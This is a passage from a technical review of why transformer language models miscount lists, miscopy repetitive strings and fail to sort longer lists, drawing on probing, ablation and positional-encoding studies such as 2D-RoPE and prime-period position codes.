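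A higher score for the anchor helps up to a point. If the anchor weighs as much as c items, its weight among k items is c/(k + c). With c = 100, going from 100 to 101 items lowers the weight by 0.0025. No other c does noticeably better at that count, because the largest possible change is about 1/(4k).

Irrelevant tokens add more error. If 1,000 of them each have an attention score 5 lower than the matching items, together they get as much attention weight as 6.7 extra matching items. This is attention dilution again, and here it biases the count upwards unless a later layer corrects for it.

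Studies of small transformers have found other limits on counting. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) proves that exact counting becomes practically unlearnable for large vocabularies once they have more tokens than the model's vectors have dimensions. Beyond that point, the tokens' directions have to overlap, so one token's count interferes with another's, and the weights needed to separate them grow. In experiments, performance changed sharply near this threshold. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) studies how attention and feed-forward layers each contribute to counting. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) finds that models with one or two layers struggle to count beyond their training range. Four-layer models can do it, but different forms of counting require different positional encodings.

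### A wrong number written late in the network

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh asked five small chat models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly.

Venkatesh then trained linear probes to predict the number of apples from the last token's residual stream, using lists of 3 to 15 apples. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes explained more than 99 percent of the variance at every layer after the embedding. In all three failing models, they still explained at least 95 percent at the layers where the wrong answer took hold.

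In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens showed the top number changing from 12 to the wrong answer, 8, at the MLP in layer 14 of 16. In the other two failing models, an MLP at a similar relative depth also produced the final wrong number. Venkatesh concludes that the models hold the correct count and that a late MLP overwrites it with a fixed wrong answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports a similar pattern for counting characters, with the correct count present early and suppressed in later layers.

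The ablations support this conclusion much better in one model than in the other:

| Apples in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer-14 MLP output set to zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer-26 MLP output set to an average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The average in the last row comes from lists of different words. Llama-3.2-3B normally answers 14 for lists of ten or more apples, but with the ablation every answer is within one of the true count, so the model probably already had a roughly correct number that the MLP obscured.

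In Llama-3.2-1B, the ablation never produced a right answer, and it turned the model's correct answer for eight apples into a wrong one. Decoding the input to layer 14 with the unembedding matrix gave 12 at every tested length from 7 to 15. The decoded count had therefore already gone wrong before this MLP acted, and the MLP mostly replaced one fixed number with another.

The overwriting also depends on format. When Venkatesh separated the apples with commas, newlines or vertical bars, Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 10. With spaces, the layer-26 MLP raised the wrong number's logit relative to the right one by 1.75. With the other separators, it lowered it by 2.1 to 4.1. Llama-3.2-1B still answered 8 with commas. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are inconsistent. According to the paper's accuracy table, it answers correctly with commas, but according to a later passage, no separator helps.

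The repeated word mattered as well. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for ten copies of "cat" or "the", but 10 for ten copies of the digit 0 or 1. An error with such a specific trigger looks more like a learned association with one kind of list than a general limit on counting. However, the internal analysis used a single prompt per condition. The ten seeds add no evidence, because the models always output their top prediction and so gave the same answer each time.

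### The same prompts, different errors

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, compared seven larger models on lists of mostly different items. All seven got the same 1,300 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 common words, rare words, foreign words or random strings. If a shared limit on attention or tokenization caused the errors, the models should have failed in similar ways, but they did not:

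- Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen 32B, and Gemma 2 27B often gave a nearby even number when the true length was odd. Qwen 2.5 72B did this less.
- OLMo 2 32B kept returning to a few mid-sized numbers.
- Llama 3.1 70B almost always answered too low.

Qwen 2.5 32B got 100 percent of common-word lists right at 10 items, 5 percent at 11, 75 percent at 12, 25 percent at 13, 85 percent at 14 and none at 15. Attention dilution and the shrinking anchor weight would each make accuracy decline steadily, so neither can produce this alternation by itself. All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, although the longest random-string lists took about four times as many tokens.

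Ait Hou and colleagues then looked for the true count inside the models, using a separate set of 520 common-word lists. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe on its last layer recovered the true count in 85 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. Probes trained to predict the model's own answer recovered only 40 to 76 percent of the wrong answers, so the true count was easier to read from the last layer than the model's wrong answer.

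They then tried to repair the failures by multiplying the output of one late MLP by −0.5, which halves its contribution and reverses its direction. To avoid exaggerating the effect by reporting the best of 16 layers, they chose the layer on half of the odd-length failures and measured the result on the other half. The change fixed 20 percent of these failures in Qwen 32B, 25 percent in Qwen 14B, and 5.5 percent in Gemma 27B. In an earlier trial on eight Gemma failures, without the split, the estimate was about 69 percent.

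Even in Qwen, the change fixed 84 answers but broke 182, so it would be a bad repair, though it is evidence that a late MLP contributes to Qwen's errors. Gemma's result is more important for explaining such failures. Gemma makes the same odd-to-even error as Qwen but barely responds to the same intervention, so models that give the same wrong answers don't necessarily share a mechanism.

### Whether the model uses the count that a probe finds

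A probe can recover the right number even if the model has no usable count. In the repeated-word lists, each extra "apple" adds one token to the prompt, so a probe could succeed by reading the last token's position. The common words in Ait Hou and colleagues' examples also take one token each.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, separated count from length by mixing the counted item with distractors in tests of six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Linear readouts recovered the count and the total length along nearly perpendicular directions, so these models represent a count distinct from length. But the readout gave the exact count more often than the model's own answer did in only three of the six models.

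A count can also be present without affecting the answer. Dai and Fan shifted the count along the readout's direction at the final token, and the models' answers almost never changed. They then copied the final token's whole last-layer state from a prompt with a different count, but restored the readout's original value. The first token of the answer still matched the other prompt's answer. So the output doesn't depend on the quantity the readout recovers at that position.

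Shifting the encoded count at every list item, from the middle layers onwards, changed the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift. In those models, later layers seem to use the count encoded at the items. A probe at the final token, the position both earlier studies examined, can miss this step.

The count may also be too imprecise to use. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count records scattered through a long text. In Qwen3-8B answering without written reasoning, a linear probe at each record predicted how many records had occurred so far. It explained 91 percent of the variance for counts from 1 to 10, with a typical error of nearly one record. When they assigned each state to the count whose average state was closest, only 46 percent of the assignments were right, so the exact count often seems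 never to have formed. Steering along the probe's direction also did not reliably change the answers.

By contrast, when Shan and colleagues removed 32 heads in Qwen3-8B that spread their attention over all the records, the model's answers changed by an average of 54.5 percent of the true count, against 4 percent when they removed random heads from the same layers. The model does collect information from the records, but the information is noisy.

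Probe accuracy also depends on the list lengths used in training. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items in Qwen 32B, it predicted about 9.9 for every list of 11 to 15. When a probe was instead trained on every length except one, it recovered the omitted length more than 70 percent of the time for lengths 11 to 14. Their finding that the true count survives is therefore evidence only about lists of 3 to 15 items, with a probe trained across that range.

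Repairs that retrain part of a model are similarly ambiguous. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues that models encode the correct count but store it in a direction misaligned with the digit tokens. Retraining only the part of the output layer that scores digits raised accuracy to 60.7 to 100 percent on four tasks when the model had to choose a digit, but accuracy in free generation stayed at zero. With a small add-on to the attention weights, accuracy in free generation reached 83 percent. But attention acts before the output layer, so this repair may have improved the count itself and not just its expression.

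The evidence for a readout failure is strongest in Llama-3.2-3B, where removing the output of one MLP revealed a nearly correct answer. For most of the other models, researchers have shown that the count is readable but not that the model would use it if nothing interfered.

### Counting limits of recent models

Short lists are becoming less useful for studying these failures. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models three worked examples before asking for the length of a list of up to 20 items. The Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters was right 78 percent of the time, the 4-billion model 96 percent and the 9-billion model 100 percent. The worked examples may account for some of the improvement over Qwen 2.5.

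Models still miscount longer lists of identical items. Dai and Fan asked 205 models to count the letter "a" in sequences like "a, a, a", increasing the length one item at a time. They define a model's counting capacity as the length at which its answers go from mostly exact to mostly wrong. Among the models for which they could establish a limit, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning.

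These are the results for some models that they tested with reasoning off and on:

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August 2026 version | 36 | at least 96 |

In a single setting, the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 518, compared with 352 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 317 for Claude Fable 5 and 226 for Grok 4.6. The measurements run to about August 2026, so they don't cover the newest models. Progress has been slow and uneven. The median was 27 for models released in 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026, and Claude Opus 5 does much worse than Opus 4.6. Repeated scans of one model can differ by 20 or 30 percent, so differences of that size between two models may be noise.

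Accuracy drops sharply at the limit. In ten models that Dai and Fan scanned repeatedly, it typically fell from 80 to 20 percent over a range about a tenth the size of the capacity. The errors also follow a pattern that a blurred total would not produce. Past the model's limit, 32 of 47 wrong answers from Gemini 3.7 Flash were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit was usually still right. If the model read the total from a single shrinking quantity, such as the anchor weight, the last digit should become wrong first.

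Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers, so it might have dropped the hundred in its reasoning text. But Gemma 4 26B answered immediately, with no reasoning text, and was most often exactly 10 too low. These models may track tens or hundreds separately from units, although nobody has identified a circuit that does this.

The format of the list changes how far a model can count, as it did for the lists of apples. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters, to 42 with spaces and to 19 with section signs (§). Replacing commas with spaces lowered the capacity of 15 of the 16 models tested through an API. Separators may matter because of a mechanism reported by Hasani and colleagues, whom Dai and Fan cite. They found an internal counter that updates at each item and uses separators as a shortcut. Differences between models accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the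 logarithm of capacity and format for only 6 percent, but a stated counting limit should still name both the model and the format.

It is less clear what happens to the count beyond the limit. In the six open-weight models, Dai and Fan took readouts fitted below each model's limit and applied them to longer lists. In the earliest layer they tested, the readout still rose with the true count, but more slowly. In the last layer it fell as the count rose, and no layer gave the exact count. This suggests that long lists damage the count itself, whereas probes could recover it on short lists. But a readout fitted on short lists may fail on longer ones even if the count is intact, as Ait Hou and colleagues' probe did.

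### What written reasoning changes

Written reasoning helps a lot with some counting tasks and hardly at all with others. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although individual models gained or lost a lot, and the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Shan and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points in all twelve comparisons, which covered 1 to 20 records in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

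This probably depends on whether the model can tell the items apart. Shan and colleagues' records were distinct, so a model could write them down one at a time. Before each new entry, some heads attended mainly to the next record in the passage. The internal states at successive entries were also much easier to separate. In Qwen3-8B, matching each state to the nearest average identified its place in the list 98 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent without reasoning. Shan and colleagues' interventions suggest that the model keeps an internal counter as it writes, even when it doesn't number the entries. Listing still fails if the model misses a record, so accuracy falls as records are added even if the miss rate is constant, and longer passages probably raise that rate.

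In a row of identical letters, a written note can't be matched to a particular letter, so the model can't reliably find its place again. Dai and Fan read 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong count. In 434 of them, the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning. In others, the model copied the sequence inaccurately and then counted the copy. The same models could follow long procedures when each step had a name. Claude Sonnet 5, which had a counting capacity of 89 letters, followed chains of about 300 links from one word to the next.

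Reasoning text also has to list the items in order to help. The reasoning model built on Qwen 32B still made the odd-to-even errors and got only 45 percent of common-word lists right. When Ait Hou and colleagues told Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B to write out the items before answering, accuracy rose to 97 to 100 percent on lists of 10 to 15 items.

These studies used different models and prompts, so the role of distinct items is still an inference. A direct test would give one model two lists of the same length, one with identical items and one with distinct items, both with and without reasoning. If success depends on the model being able to find its place in the list, reasoning should help much more with the distinct items.

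## Copying: matching content against tracking position

Copying looks easier than counting because the whole answer is already in the input. Before each new token, the model only has to find its place in the source. Context-based copying searches the source for the last few tokens the model wrote and outputs the token that followed them. Position-based copying retrieves the source token whose index comes next.

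### Two procedures on one string

Suppose the source is

a b c d a b e

and context-based copying matches the last two tokens. The segment "a b" occurs twice, so the match is sometimes ambiguous:

| Written so far | Position-based copying outputs | Context-based copying outputs |
|---|---|---|
| a b | c (token 3) | c or e |
| a b c | d (token 4) | d |
| a b c d a b | e (token 7) | c or e |

A model that chooses e at the third step writes "a b e", reaches the end of the source, and stops four tokens early. A model that chooses c at the seventh step jumps back to the middle of the source and may repeat "c d a b" indefinitely. The same ambiguity can cause both truncated and endless copies. Matching three tokens would resolve the ambiguity in this string, but any fixed context length fails on strings with longer repeats.

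Position-based copying works even when tokens repeat, but it depends on the string's length. If one separator stands between a source of n tokens and its copy, the right token is always n places before the latest token. The model has to look back 7 places in this example and 70 places in a string ten times as long. Standard positional encodings handle this growing distance badly, and the C-RASP guarantee doesn't cover copying arbitrary strings.

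### How far context alone can go

On random strings, context-based copying works at surprising lengths. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, constructed a two-layer transformer that matches the last n tokens. They proved that its chance of miscopying a string is lower than the chance that the string contains a repeated n-gram, a sequence of n tokens that occurs twice. For a string of L tokens drawn independently and uniformly from D symbols, the chance of a repeat is less than

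L² · D^(−n)

There are fewer than L² pairs of positions, and each pair matches with probability D^(−n), so the probability of any match is below L²D^(−n). With 26 letters and n = 5, this bound is 0.0008 at length 100 and 0.08 at length 1,000. With two symbols and n = 5, it exceeds 1 at both lengths and is therefore uninformative. For 1,000 binary symbols, the bound falls below 0.01 only with a context of at least 27 tokens.

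The formula assumes random tokens. In a log file, or in measurements of a regular wave, the same five tokens are almost certain to recur, so the formula no longer guarantees accurate copying. The guarantee also covers only the first L tokens of output, so it doesn't establish that the model stops in the right place.

To test whether training produces this procedure, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers with about 160 million parameters on random strings of up to 50 tokens. The best model used Hard-ALiBi, an encoding in which some heads see only a few recent tokens and the others get no position information. It copied strings of up to 1,000 tokens almost perfectly. The team then overwrote one segment of each test string with a copy of another segment. Accuracy held steady for duplicates of up to four tokens and began to fall at five, roughly as expected if the model were using a five-token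 lookup.

Such a lookup would fail on at most about 4 percent of random 1,000-letter strings, so success on long random strings can't show whether a model copies by matching context or by tracking position.

### What repetition in training changes

Context-based copying fits training strings almost perfectly if n-grams rarely repeat within them, so training does little to favor any other method. In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024) trained eight-layer NoPE models to imitate ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that often answers by repeating part of the user's sentence. The sentences consisted of random letters, and the researchers varied how often n-grams repeated by changing how unevenly the letters occurred.

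Models trained with the least repetition did well on sentences like those in their training data and far worse on repetitive ones. Training on the most repetitive sentences took longer, and the resulting models did poorly on varied sentences. Moderate repetition produced the best generalization.

Attention scores in the last layer changed similarly. Friedman and colleagues compared the scores of tokens with the right context but the wrong index against those with the right index but the wrong context. In models trained on varied sentences, tokens with the right context scored higher once at least three tokens matched. Only in the model trained with moderate repetition did tokens with the right index still score higher at the longest context tested. The researchers averaged the scores over heads and didn't intervene on them, so the results indicate which tokens the models favoured but not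 which heads determine the answer.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that copying binary strings depends on training data in a similar way. Transformers trained on random strings of up to 100 symbols, with both symbols equally likely, copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on strings in which one symbol was much more common. Training on strings with varied proportions, and therefore more repetition, mostly fixed this within the training range, but the models still failed on longer strings under all four standard encodings, including RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE.

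### Copying errors in large language models

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and set it to low for Gemini. One task was to copy strings of 128 to 4,095 binary symbols. Another was to rewrite 200 to 500 comma-separated numbers, which repeated every 2 to 10 entries, as a Python list. All five models failed on a substantial share of inputs that fitted easily into their context windows. Accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50 percent.

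Those results don't separate the effect of length from that of repetition, so Wen and colleagues ran a further test with the length fixed at 1,000 symbols. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until it filled the string, then flipped each symbol with a set probability. With blocks of four, flipping 2 percent of symbols leaves 92 percent of the blocks intact, and flipping 20 percent leaves 41 percent. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all became less accurate as more blocks stayed intact. Since the length never changed, repetition must have made the task harder.

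*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) reports similar results for letters, using a partly overlapping set of models. Models that copied random letters almost perfectly sometimes wrote far too much or stopped early when the source contained long runs of one letter. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 69 of its 250 strings of one repeated letter. Losing track of position doesn't explain an empty answer, so the accuracy figures probably combine several kinds of failure. These figures don't apply to the newer models released since both sets of tests.

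The same weakness appears in text more natural than repetitive strings. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave Llama and Qwen models paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text, to copy. They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it at different places in the paragraph. When they aligned each copy with its source, almost all the points where a correct stretch ended and an error began were at ambiguous tokens.

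The strength of this evidence depends on how common ambiguous tokens are. If 90 percent of the tokens in a paragraph were ambiguous, about 90 percent of randomly placed errors would start at one. The definition uses a context of one token, and a model that reliably matched the last five tokens would rarely be confused by such ambiguity. The errors therefore suggest that these models sometimes match a much shorter context.

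### A mixture of both procedures

Repetition can't explain every failure, because models also miscopy long random strings. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, fine-tuned pretrained models on random strings of up to 50 tokens. Accuracy was close to 100 percent on short strings, then dropped abruptly at a length that differed between models.

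They attribute the drop to limited capacity. A transformer with finite precision can distinguish only finitely many inputs, so it can produce only finitely many outputs, and beyond some length it cannot produce almost any string. But their limit on output length for prompts of any length grows exponentially with the width of the model's vectors. For a width of 1,000, even very coarse precision gives a limit of more than 10^600 tokens. Their tighter limit allows outputs many times longer than the prompt, which is more than copying needs because the prompt already contains the whole string. Neither limit explains failures at the lengths they tested, so it seems more likely that the model never learned to look back more than 50 tokens.

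Wen and colleagues think that trained models combine content matching with position tracking, which would explain why repetition and length both impair copying. They examined a two-layer RoPE model on a 100-symbol string that it miscopied, although its training had included strings of that length. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the source, which the model could use to track its position. Other attention went to tokens a fixed distance back, which could supply the context for matching. The single head in the second layer attended to the right source token but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens nearby. On a longer string, the attention to the markers became fragmented beyond the training length.

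These attention maps are consistent with a mixture of content matching and position tracking, but they don't show that the model uses both. On a correct copy, both procedures attend to the same source token, and a head that attends a fixed distance back could be part of either. Blocking attention to the markers would be a better test. If the markers supply position, blocking them should increase errors most on repetitive strings, where context doesn't identify the next token to copy.

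The same paper proves that no one-layer transformer can copy every binary string of up to five symbols if its positional encoding depends only on distance, as RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE do. How far back the model must look depends on the source's length, and a single layer can't compute that length and then use it. Two layers with RoPE are enough, because the first can build position features that the second compares. So deeper models that fail within this construction's range have failed to learn a procedure they could express. The construction needs larger weights for longer strings, so it doesn't contradict the earlier proof about limit transformers.

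### Putting the copy underneath the source

With 2D-RoPE, the encoding that Wen and colleagues propose, the look-back distance no longer grows with n. Each token gets a row number and a column number, and every line break starts a new row at column 0. Half of each query and key rotates according to the row and half according to the column. If the source and the copy are on separate lines, the token to be copied is always in the previous row at a fixed column offset, so the head can find it without information about n. This resembles position coupling, except that the alignment comes from the line breaks and doesn't have to be designed for the task.

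One-layer 2D-RoPE models trained on strings of up to 100 symbols copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times that length. The advantage also carried over to pretrained language models. These are exact-match percentages for models with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on binary strings of up to about 1,000 symbols in which one symbol was often more common:

| Encoding | Length 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
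|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

RoPE and 2D-RoPE had similar average scores on common-sense tests, at 45.9 and 46.8 percent. When the researchers replaced the line break between source and copy with an asterisk, 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage on longer strings. The gain therefore depends on aligned columns rather than on a general benefit of the new encoding. A variant that learns its own coordinates still generalized with the asterisk. As with other changes of encoding, this success doesn't show what went wrong inside GPT-5.5 or the other models that failed.

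### Why a run of identical tokens can lose its length

A string of one repeated letter is the hardest case for context-based copying because every context away from the ends is the same. The model can always predict which letter to write, but to stop correctly it has to compare how many letters it has written with how many are in the source.

Guo and colleagues prove that rounding can make this comparison impossible. Softmax adds one exponential per token. Suppose each exponential is 1 and the computer keeps eight significant binary digits. It can store 256 and 258 but not 257, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256 and the sum stops growing. A run of 300 letters and a run of 3,000 then produce the same sum, average and output from the head.

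In a NoPE model of any width with D layers and p-bit numbers, the next-token scores stop depending on the length of the final run after at most about D × 2^p tokens. If such a model correctly writes the last letter of a very long run, its scores are identical at the next step, so it keeps writing that letter when it should stop.

The proof covers NoPE and some versions of ALiBi, but not RoPE. It also assumes that the computer adds the exponentials one at a time and rounds after each addition. With 24 significant binary digits, the sum in the example would not stall until it reached about 16.8 million, so this mechanism is unlikely to explain why a large language model miscopies 300 letters.

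Experiments in the same paper also suggest that rounding is only part of the problem. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer models on strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of them with long runs. These are average exact-match scores over three seeds, just below the longest training length:

| Encoding | Random letters | Runs averaging about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
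| Hard-ALiBi | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| ALiBi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| RoPE | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.26 |

The training data included strings of this length, so the failures aren't due to input length. Hard-ALiBi does best on random letters and poorly on runs, as expected if it copies by matching context. The proof doesn't cover RoPE or this version of ALiBi, but models using them also fail on single-letter strings, possibly because of the limited resolution that also affects counting.

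### Position codes with prime periods

A model can avoid that loss of resolution by storing position as several remainders instead of one shrinking quantity. RoPE's rotations affect only the attention weights. Guo and colleagues instead use VO-rotation, which rotates the value that a head returns by an angle proportional to the distance it came from.

In this construction, a first-layer head attends only to the latest marker, which is either the start of the source or the start of the copy. If the rotation completes a circle every five positions, the returned value gives the distance from the marker modulo 5. Four heads with periods 5, 7, 11 and 13 give four remainders. By the Chinese remainder theorem, each distance from 0 to 5,004 has a unique set of remainders, because 5 · 7 · 11 · 13 = 5,005.

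Suppose the model has written 23 letters:

1. The remainders of 23 are 3, 2, 1 and 10.
2. The second layer adds one to each and looks for the source position with remainders 4, 3, 2 and 11, which is position 24.
3. If position 24 holds a letter, the model copies it. If the source had only 23 letters, position 24 holds the end-of-input marker, and the model stops.

The same rule handles copying and stopping, and it determines position without using the letters. Small periods also make the code resistant to rounding. With a period of 13, neighbouring positions are about 28 degrees apart, whereas with a single rotation of period 5,005 they would be only 0.07 degrees apart. With more primes, a two-layer model of this kind can copy every string up to any chosen length and stop correctly.

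Trained two-layer models with these four periods behave much the same way. After training on strings of up to 2,000 letters, they were perfect at every length tested in that range. From 2,008 to 5,000 letters, their average accuracy was 98.0 percent on random letters, 99.6 percent on runs and 99.8 percent on single-letter strings. At 5,008, the first length tested beyond 5,005, accuracy fell to 0.35 percent on random letters and 25 percent on runs.

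The remainders explain where the drop occurs. In a source of 5,008 letters, letters 5,006, 5,007 and 5,008 have the same remainders as letters 1, 2 and 3, and the end marker has the same remainders as letter 4. When a string repeats a single letter, confusing two positions can cause an error only if one of them holds the end marker. Accuracy on those strings at length 5,008 was 73, 91 and 3 percent for the three seeds.

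The break just after 5,005 letters is much stronger evidence for a mechanism than a general decline with length. Training stopped at 2,000 letters, and a model that matched context wouldn't be expected to break just after 5,005. If changing one remainder inside a trained model made it jump to the predicted letter, that would directly confirm the explanation.

### Looking right and looking left

An induction head retrieves the token to the right of an earlier match, but copying a string backwards requires the token to the left. Veitsman and colleagues call a head that retrieves this token an anti-induction head. An anti-induction head can rely on the same previous-token head as an induction head. In the string "k d m", the previous-token head stores at m the fact that d came before it. When m occurs again, the anti-induction head attends to the first m and outputs the stored d.

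Pretrained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters consistently did better at looking right than left, on strings of only 10 to 50 tokens. In theory, the two directions should be equally hard, because a C-RASP program exists for copying unique tokens forwards if and only if one exists for copying them backwards, and the same holds for repeated tokens. The difference also appeared in a practical task, where Llama models listed software changes almost perfectly in their original order but did worse in reverse.

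Ablating induction heads ruined forward copying of unique tokens but had little effect on backward copying, while ablating anti-induction heads did the reverse. Veitsman and colleagues suggest that pretraining strengthens induction heads more than anti-induction heads because predicting what comes next is more often useful in ordinary text.

To separate the effects of pretraining from more basic limits, researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on inputs of up to 100 tokens, using random position offsets, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. The runs that fitted their training data copied unique tokens perfectly in both directions. Fine-tuning also strengthened the attention heads used for copying in each direction.

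When tokens repeated, however, GPT-2's accuracy on the longer strings still dropped in both directions after fine-tuning. The original Llama and Qwen models had copied repeated tokens forwards almost perfectly at up to 50 tokens, which could have suggested that pretraining had solved the problem.

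## Sorting: two learned procedures and the inputs that separate them

A model that writes a sorted list one number at a time doesn't need the list's length. At each step, it has to find the smallest input value above the one it just wrote. If no value occurs twice, a single attention head can do this without using position. Many trained sorters still fail on lists longer than those in training. Gatmiry and colleagues trained models that differed only in their initial weights, found that some failed and others didn't, and traced much of the difference to how closely the values are spaced.

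### Same task, same data, two kinds of model

The input is K different whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to N, followed by a separator. For example, after "7 2 9" and the separator, the model writes 2, 7, 9. The gap at each step is the distance from the current number to the next one in the output, so the gaps here are 5 and 2.

In most experiments, the training lists had 16 numbers and the test lists had from 2 to N. The transformers had two layers with one head each and no positional encoding. Training ran for 60,000 steps on new random lists, well past the point where the models sorted perfectly.

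The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained model. Exact match stayed perfect in some models, which they call single-stage, and fell to about zero in the rest, which they call two-stage. Removing the first attention layer ruined performance in every model. With both layers intact, both kinds were perfect at the training length, but only the two-stage models remained almost perfect on much longer lists.

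### Finding the next number with one attention layer

In a single-stage model, the head attends most to the next larger number and less to the numbers just above it. The output is sometimes right even when a wrong number gets the most attention. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that attention narrows the options to a few candidates, and that the MLPs and the unembedding matrix then determine which one is output.

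Close spacing makes this choice harder. Suppose the head gives no weight to numbers that aren't larger than the current one, and that its score for each larger number falls by 0.2 per unit of distance. If the numbers are 15 apart, the correct next number gets a weight of 0.95. If they are consecutive and the list is long, the correct number gets 0.18 and the one after it gets 0.15. The correct number ranks first in both cases, but in the second the later layers have to select it when the weights are almost equal.

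Training may not produce a steeper slope than the training data requires, even though a steeper one would help. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer models with two heads and no MLP, mostly on lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. They varied the average gap and measured the slope, which is how quickly the heads' scores fell as numbers got larger. The slope was roughly inversely proportional to the average gap. This is a correlation, because they did not change the slope inside a trained model to see which gaps it could then sort.

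The spacing of the training data also affected what the two heads learned to do. At first, both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. If the gaps between numbers in the training lists varied a lot, the heads then usually divided the numbers into separate ranges. With less variation, one head copied every number while the other weakly suppressed the same numbers. With even less variation, the second head became almost inactive. A model trained on closely spaced lists had a much higher loss on widely spaced ones, even though both kinds of list contained ten numbers.

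### What the second attention layer adds

At typical gaps, the second head in a two-stage model attends most to the correct number about 99.5 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent for the first head. Gatmiry and colleagues propose two reasons why this arrangement works on longer lists.

The first is that the layers handle different gap sizes. As the gap grows, the first head attends less to the unsorted input and more to the separator and the numbers already written, neither of which can be the answer. Most two-stage models also remain perfectly accurate at gaps of 1 when the second attention layer is removed. In one breakdown, accuracy at gaps of 1 without that layer depended on the size of the current number. It was near chance for small numbers and close to perfect above about 250.

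To test this division, the researchers redirected attention to a chosen wrong number in 23 two-stage models trained on 32 numbers from 1 to 512. One intervention changed what the first head passed directly to later parts of the model but left the second attention layer's input unchanged. The other changed where the second head attended. An intervention succeeded if the model then wrote the chosen number.

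At a gap of 1, both interventions could succeed, but their success rates varied widely between models. On about 20 percent of inputs, either one worked on its own. The first head's direct influence was substantially lower at a gap of 10 and close to zero at 20, while redirecting the second head succeeded almost every time at both gaps. This is good evidence that the second head determines the answer when the gap is large.

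The second proposed reason is that the first head gives the second an upper bound on the answer. Suppose the model has just written 250:

1. The first head attends mainly to a larger number in the input, such as 270.
2. The first MLP turns this information into a signal at the current position.
3. The second head uses the signal in its query and gives high scores to numbers between 250 and 270.

The second head then has to rank only the numbers in a narrow window. When the researchers forced the first head to attend to a chosen number, the number the second head ranked highest usually lay between 250 and the chosen one. It rose with the chosen number, then levelled off at about 300. Restricting the second attention layer's input to the first MLP's output lowered exact match by at most 0.05 percentage points in 13 of 15 two-stage models, which supports the second and third steps.

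It is still a hypothesis that the narrower search makes the second head more accurate. The upper-bound pattern also broke down when the chosen number was very close to the current one, as it usually is in a very long list. The hint therefore probably helps most at intermediate lengths, and the first layer's handling of small gaps matters more in the longest lists.

The number of candidates fits this account. At the training length, an average of 3.6 numbers each received more than 0.04 of the attention in single-stage models, compared with about 1.5 in each layer of two-stage models. At eight times that length, the first-layer averages were 8.7 in single-stage models and 3.1 in two-stage models. The average in the second layer of two-stage models grew faster than in the first and reached about 6 at 16 times the training length, so attention still spreads in these models, but more slowly than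 in single-stage models.

### Why longer lists are more crowded

With N fixed, a longer list has to pack more numbers into the same range. The chance that two particular neighbours, such as 41 and 42, are both in the list is K(K − 1)/(N(N − 1)). There are N − 1 such pairs, so the expected number of gaps equal to 1 is K(K − 1)/N. A list has K − 1 gaps, so the expected share is

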